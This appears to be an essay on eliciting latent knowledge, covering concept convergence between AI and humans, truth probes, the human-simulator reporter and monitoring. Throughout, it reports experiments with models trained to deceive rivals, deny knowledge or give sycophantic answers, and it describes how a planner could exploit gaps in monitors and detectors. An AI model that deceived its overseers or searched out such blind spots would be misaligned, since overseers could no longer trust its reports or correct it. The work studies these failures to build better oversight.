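Yudkowsky expects AI concepts to differ most from ours where they depend on the thinker's own internals, as he thinks concepts of human values do. The moral ratings are evidence against the strongest form of this view, in which an AI would have nothing resembling our moral concepts, because they show that at least some language models can judge everyday deeds much as people do.

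But the studies don't test his ranking, because none of them compares a model's concept of harm with its concept of an electron on the same measure. They also can't show whether moral concepts would form without human data, because the models learned from writing in which people often express moral judgments. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, provided that test for chess concepts, but the rules of chess don't lead a player to develop concepts of consent or betrayal.

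The moral studies also used sentences that researchers or language models wrote, or posts that people had already published. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's work suggests a harder test, in which researchers could search for descriptions of actions that score as high as possible on a model's direction for moral goodness, then ask people whether the actions are good. If the highest-scoring descriptions were nonsense, or described something terrible in pleasant language, a correlation of 0.97 on ordinary actions would offer little reassurance.

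### Having a concept and being guided by it

An AI could have an accurate concept of human welfare without caring about it, just as a confidence trickster understands trust very well and uses that understanding to cheat people. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes a similar point about people, who have concepts of complete selfishness and complete altruism although neither describes what motivates them. A concept determines how someone sorts actions, but not which actions they want to take.

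Researchers can often read a concept from a network that doesn't use it. To check whether AlphaZero used its concepts, Schut and colleagues strengthened the direction for a known strategic idea and gave the network puzzles that required it. The network solved more of them, especially when the direction matched the idea accurately. Yu and colleagues ran a similar test on directions for moral foundations. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the harder they pushed along the direction, the more the model's answers to a moral questionnaire changed.

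So these concepts can affect what a network does, but removing a single direction may not remove a concept. In one Qwen model, *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* deleted the direction for valence and trained a new classifier on what was left. The classifier could still tell positive from negative sentences, scoring 0.907 out of 1, compared with 0.909 before the deletion. A safety tool that monitored only the original direction could miss the same information in other directions.

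An effect on answers is also weaker evidence than an effect on goals. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave a moral questionnaire to models from most of the major developers. The moral foundations behind their answers differed between models and from those of a nationally representative sample of people, and the differences grew as the models became more capable. These differences could arise without diverging concepts, because two people can agree about what loyalty is and disagree about how much it matters, and developers also train their models to answer such questions in particular ways. But the result suggests that shared concepts won't necessarily produce shared priorities.

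AlphaZero is a clearer example, because we know what its training rewarded. It can represent human ideas such as material and king safety, yet it gives up material and exposes its king more readily than people do when that helps it win. Those ideas are useful to it only as means to winning. A future AI might treat human welfare the same way, as something it has to understand to predict people or get their approval. To find out, researchers would have to see what the AI does when human welfare conflicts with whatever else its training rewarded, and none of these studies of moral concepts included such a conflict.

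## Which worst-case demands the evidence lets us relax

The worst-case standard combines four demands, and the evidence about networks doesn't bear on all of them equally:

- The method must handle any world model the AI could have.
- It may not assume that the AI has human concepts.
- It must hold on inputs that somebody, or a planner, has selected because they break it.
- It may not rely on an AI generalising correctly from cases people can check to cases they can't.

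A designer can drop one of these demands and keep the others. Similarly, a locksmith can reasonably assume that every burglar has hands without assuming that burglars try doors at random.

### Any world model, however alien

In ARC's game, the breaker can give the AI any variables that predict well. The best reason to restrict this freedom is that separately trained language models share many features, and that a program can translate between some models' summaries of texts without any matched examples. Such translation would be nearly impossible if each network had its own arbitrary ontology.

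But researchers have compared only a narrow range of networks. Almost all of them learned from human text and pictures, and most have one of a few designs. Even within that range, a ready-made linear translation failed for five of nine language models, and a predictor built on an older vision network remained unlike the rest. A system that learned mostly from its own experiments would differ more from all of these networks.

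Whether we can drop the demand therefore depends on the standard we use. Convergence makes most alien world models improbable for systems trained on human data, at least for concepts of ordinary objects. That is enough to drop the demand under a typical-case standard, as long as designers check again whenever the training or design changes substantially. Christiano and colleagues would still keep it, because they give up a failure story only when it contradicts something known about the world.

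### Whether the AI has the concept at all

It would be wasteful to design every safety method as though networks had no human-like concepts. If an AI already has the concept of a diamond, a method only has to find it. Researchers have used simple classifiers to find chess concepts, moral distinctions and the truth of plain statements in networks' activity, and the dimensions that vision networks share tend to be the ones that most resemble human vision.

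An experiment in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) shows where the assumption can fail. It uses a hypothetical person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. When Llama 70B judged which of two poems was better, using a method that requires no human labels, it did no better than guessing. The model undoubtedly has a concept of the sun, but it has no reason to connect that concept with a poem's quality.

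The example is deliberately unfair because nobody could guess such a preference, but an AI can have all the ingredients of a concept without having the concept a person means. "What this patient would agree to" is closer to the preference about poems than to "diamond", because it depends on facts about one person that the AI may never have had a reason to combine.

It seems reasonable to assume that a model trained on human data has our concepts of physical objects and simple facts. But designers should test whether it has our concepts of consent, harm and manipulation, one concept at a time.

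### When a planner finds the errors

Similarity scores are averages over ordinary items, so we can learn very little from them about the items a planner selects. If two systems agreed perfectly on 9,999 of 10,000 photographs and disagreed completely on the last one, their average agreement would still be 0.9999.

The following illustration shows why rare errors matter. Suppose a translation from an AI's concepts into ours is wrong on 1 plan in 1,000, and every error makes a bad plan look better than any good one. A planner draws N plans independently and chooses the one that looks best. It avoids a bad plan only if the translation is right about all N, so

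P(bad plan chosen) = 1 − 0.999ᴺ

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a translation that is a thousand times more accurate.

| Plans compared | Wrong on 1 in 1,000 | Wrong on 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 1% |

Closer agreement between an AI's concepts and ours would lower the error rate when translating between them, but searching through more plans can cancel the gain. If the translation is wrong on one plan in a million, a search through a million plans still lets a bad plan through 63% of the time. It would also be hard to confirm that a translation is this good. To be 95% confident that it is wrong on fewer than one plan in a million, testers would need about 3 million random cases without an error.

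The result depends most on the assumption that every error produces the best-looking plan. If the bad plan only ties with 100 good ones and the planner breaks ties at random, the chance of choosing it is about 1%. The result also assumes that errors are independent. If the 1,000 plans are variations on 50 ideas, and the variations on each idea are either all translated correctly or all mistranslated, the probability falls from 63% to about 5%. But a planner that improves its plans step by step towards a higher score may reach an error much sooner than one that draws plans at random. Attacks on image classifiers find errors through this kind of step-by-step search.

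Designers can reduce the problem by having the planner pick at random among all the plans that pass, though it will then usually miss the best one. They could also require a second translation to agree. If its errors were independent of the first's, both would be wrong on only one plan in a million. But if it repeated half of the first translation's errors, both would be wrong on 1 in 2,000, and a search through 1,000 plans would still find a shared error 39% of the time. Convergence reduces safety here, because networks that represent the world alike are more likely to make the same mistakes.

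We can arguably relax this demand where no search takes place, because a model that answers one question about one human-written plan will be wrong at roughly its average rate. That reasoning fails once someone uses the model's answers to choose between thousands of plans.

### Two reporters in a model that shares every concept

The remaining demand concerns generalisation, and even a perfect match between concepts wouldn't meet it. If an AI's variables were exactly ours, it would have one for whether the diamond is in the vault and another for whether a viewer would believe it is, because people know that camera footage can fool viewers. The direct translator would report the first variable, and the human simulator would report the second.

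As before, both reporters fit the training data perfectly. We can't use a similarity score to tell them apart either, because it compares the AI's concepts with ours and is the same whichever variable the reporter reads. Preferring short translations doesn't obviously help, because both translations are now short.

The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues applies to this situation. Christiano and colleagues were very unsure how much of the remaining difficulty comes from the mismatch between ontologies, and thought it could be 50% or only 5%.

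A small experiment produces the same ambiguity in a real network. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B on a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model was trained to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Jayabahu then fitted probes, simple classifiers that detect a property from a weighted sum of a network's activity.

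Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random true case above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that ranks the cases almost exactly backwards scores near 0.

Jayabahu fitted one probe only on conversations with allies, where the truth and the rewarded answer are always the same. In the model's final layer, this probe scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals because it tracked the rewarded answer instead of the truth. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activity, so the truth could still be read from that layer.

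Passing a test on ordinary cases did not rule out failure on others. In a related experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies, but on one set of conversations with rivals, one scored 0.986 and the other 0.080.

The game is very simple, and because the prompt states the bit, the successful probe may just be reading a copy of it. That probe was also trained on labelled lies, which nobody would have for a system that hasn't yet been caught lying. Jayabahu offers no way to train a probe without them.

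Probing earlier layers might help. There, the probe fitted only on allies did read the truth in conversations with rivals. Christiano and colleagues had considered a rule that would exploit this by favouring reporters that read the early stages of the AI's computation. An AI that predicts a theft has to work out that the diamond is gone before it works out what the camera will show.

They also found a case in which the rule fails. A careful robber disables the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is disabled, the AI can tell that viewers will believe the diamond is safe, but it can't yet tell whether the robber will take it, so what people will believe is settled before the truth is.

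### Reading knowledge from models that answer wrongly

Other experiments test whether probes find the truth in practice, even though no theorem guarantees that they will. In an early study, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. In Bob's sums, for example, the first digit of the answer is one too high.

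In the hardest test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions, then applied them to Bob's hardest ones. A probe that followed the models' mistakes scored 0.53 on average. A probe trained on correct labels for Alice's questions scored 0.87 on her hard ones, which is roughly the most one could hope for. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about three quarters of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the questions didn't also become harder.

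Results varied widely around the average. The best method recovered 92% of the difference on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on school science questions. Probes on the middle layers usually still tracked the truth, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's false answer, much as in Jayabahu's game.

This is encouraging for an optimist, especially since the share recovered rose with model capability. But the models had been trained to say something other than what they already knew, following rules that each fit in a sentence. People could also check the answer to every "hard" question, which any scored experiment requires.

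Researchers have since developed many other methods for finding out what a model knows. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes decoders that learn to interpret a network's activity, and proposes training a second persona inside the model to report on it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use facts they denied knowing. Reading the models' internal activity helped an auditor guess these facts, but methods that used only the models' inputs and outputs helped more.

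### How far a probe reaches beyond its training cases

More recent studies are less reassuring about generalisation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested probes on progressively harder statements. A probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" also worked on sentences with "not" and on pairs of facts joined together. It did much worse when the model had to count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five.

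Training the probe on a slightly harder task didn't fix this. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The model's activity therefore contained information about the answer that the transferred probe missed.

Arithmetic was similar, with a probe trained on two-step sums scoring below 0.65 on three-step sums. That result is harder to interpret because the model may not have worked out the answers. With one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three-step sums scored only 0.59. Poulis and colleagues tested models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, and larger models might do better. They also read the models' activity at the end of the prompt, before the models could write out any reasoning.

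Besides difficulty, the kind of lie can be an obstacle. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained probes in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds. A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But the probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model drops its own answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.

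That exception is worrying because a sycophantic model, like a human simulator, reports what a person believes. The model still represented the distinction, since a probe trained on all the kinds of case together did well on all of them. But later training made the distinction harder to find. Probes trained on four kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the original model and 0.62 after its developers turned it into a chatbot.

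*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for finding the truth with labels for easy cases only, or with no labels. The researchers gave a model right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems and added a remark that some character agreed with one of them. With this remark, most methods became more than 10 percentage points less accurate. When the task was to judge whether political claims were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted the claims by political leaning instead. Combining several probes helped only partly.

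In one contrary result, a probe trained only on simple comparisons of numbers separated malicious computer commands from safe ones with a score of 0.87 in a 70-billion-parameter model and 0.67 in an 8-billion-parameter model. Probes trained on easy cases can therefore transfer to surprisingly different tasks, and transfer may improve with model size, but nobody can yet predict when it will work.

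On this evidence, designers shouldn't drop the demand about generalisation. The failures occurred in models that clearly contained the relevant distinction, as we should expect if a model's having a concept doesn't guarantee that we can find it.

### Whether to wait for a method that always works

An optimist can accept all of this and still think the worst-case standard is a mistake, because a method that works on the systems people build is worth more than a perfect method that nobody finds. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. In 2026, Friedl and colleagues were still working out a precise statement of the problem, and they offered no solution. Companies have released several generations of models in the meantime.

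The optimist can add that convergence is measurable. If AI systems begin to outgrow human concepts, their similarity to people should fall and old probes should stop working on new models. Researchers could watch for both signs and return to worst-case methods if convergence began to reverse.

The worst-case reply is that this monitoring relies on the concepts it is supposed to check. People choose the test items, supply the labels and judge which things are alike, so they can detect a divergence only in situations they understand. An AI could keep our concept of a diamond in every test case and depart from it only for a kind of tampering that nobody has thought of. Canavan and colleagues similarly point out that methods that work without labels are most useful where nobody can check the answers, so a failure may go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

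Both arguments seem right, but about different failures. A broad drift away from human concepts would affect thousands of test items, so researchers would probably notice it in time. A narrow split wouldn't show up in average scores, but a planner could still exploit it. Monitoring is therefore a good reason to relax the demands about alien world models and missing concepts, but not those about search and generalisation.

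### Assuming shared concepts while testing for failure

An intermediate policy is to build methods that assume shared concepts and to keep testing that assumption where it is most likely to fail. The table lists a suggested test for each of the four demands.

| Assumption | Test | What it measures | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world model is of a familiar kind | Fit the usual translation to each new model | Share of texts or features it matches | A sharp drop from one generation to the next |
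| The AI has the human concept | Train a probe on labelled cases of many kinds | Score on new cases of each kind | Poor scores even with plenty of labels |
| The translation survives search | Have another AI look for plans on which it is wrong | Number of plans searched before the first error | Errors within the planner's own search budget |
| The reporter generalises | Stage tampering that fools viewers but not the testers | How often the reporter gives the true answer instead of the viewers' | Answers that follow the viewers |

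The staged tampering matters most because it is the only one of these tests that directly separates the two reporters. No number of ordinary cases can do this. Testers should also make the tampering gradually harder to detect and record how quickly the reporter gets worse, since a steep decline on cases they can check is a warning about cases they can't. The breaker's thorough human simulator would still pass, because it spots every trick a person could invent.

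Refitting a probe for each new version of a model can hide a real change or make one appear where there is none, because the probe changes along with the model. Jayabahu therefore recommends also reporting results from one fixed probe. Across 14 versions of a prompt, refitted probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000, while a fixed probe scored from 0.875 to 1.000.

Another option is to look for unusual activity without asking the model anything. Mallen and colleagues listed the outputs of the probes at every layer as a vector x, and calculated the average μ and the covariance Σ of these vectors on Alice's easy questions. They then scored each new case by its distance from the average:

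distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

A case scores high if its outputs are far from the average, or if they occur in a combination that the easy questions didn't produce. The best detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, without any examples of Bob's behaviour.

A planner that searches through enough plans can still find errors that a good detector misses. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the errors in the earlier illustration. Undetected errors then affect 1 plan in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, but a search through 10,000 plans would still have a 63% chance of finding at least one. To benefit from the detector, designers also have to limit how many plans the planner compares, or stop it from learning which plans the detector flags.

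*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to improve the reporter itself. It trains a model under several levels of oversight and tells the model which level applies, in the hope that the model will behave as an ideal evaluator would want. The method would make good use of shared concepts if the model understands what better oversight means. But no one can supply the ideal evaluator's ratings during training, so the method depends on the same kind of generalisation as the probes and would need the same staged tests.

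Designers also have to decide what happens when a test fails or can't cover a case. The SmartVault could reject any plan on which its reporters disagree. If no plan were left, it could fall back on simple actions its owner can understand, such as locking the door and calling the police. It would then stop fewer robberies than a vault free to use any plan. Christiano and colleagues worry about this loss of performance because if plans that nobody understands work much better, somebody will have a strong incentive to use them.
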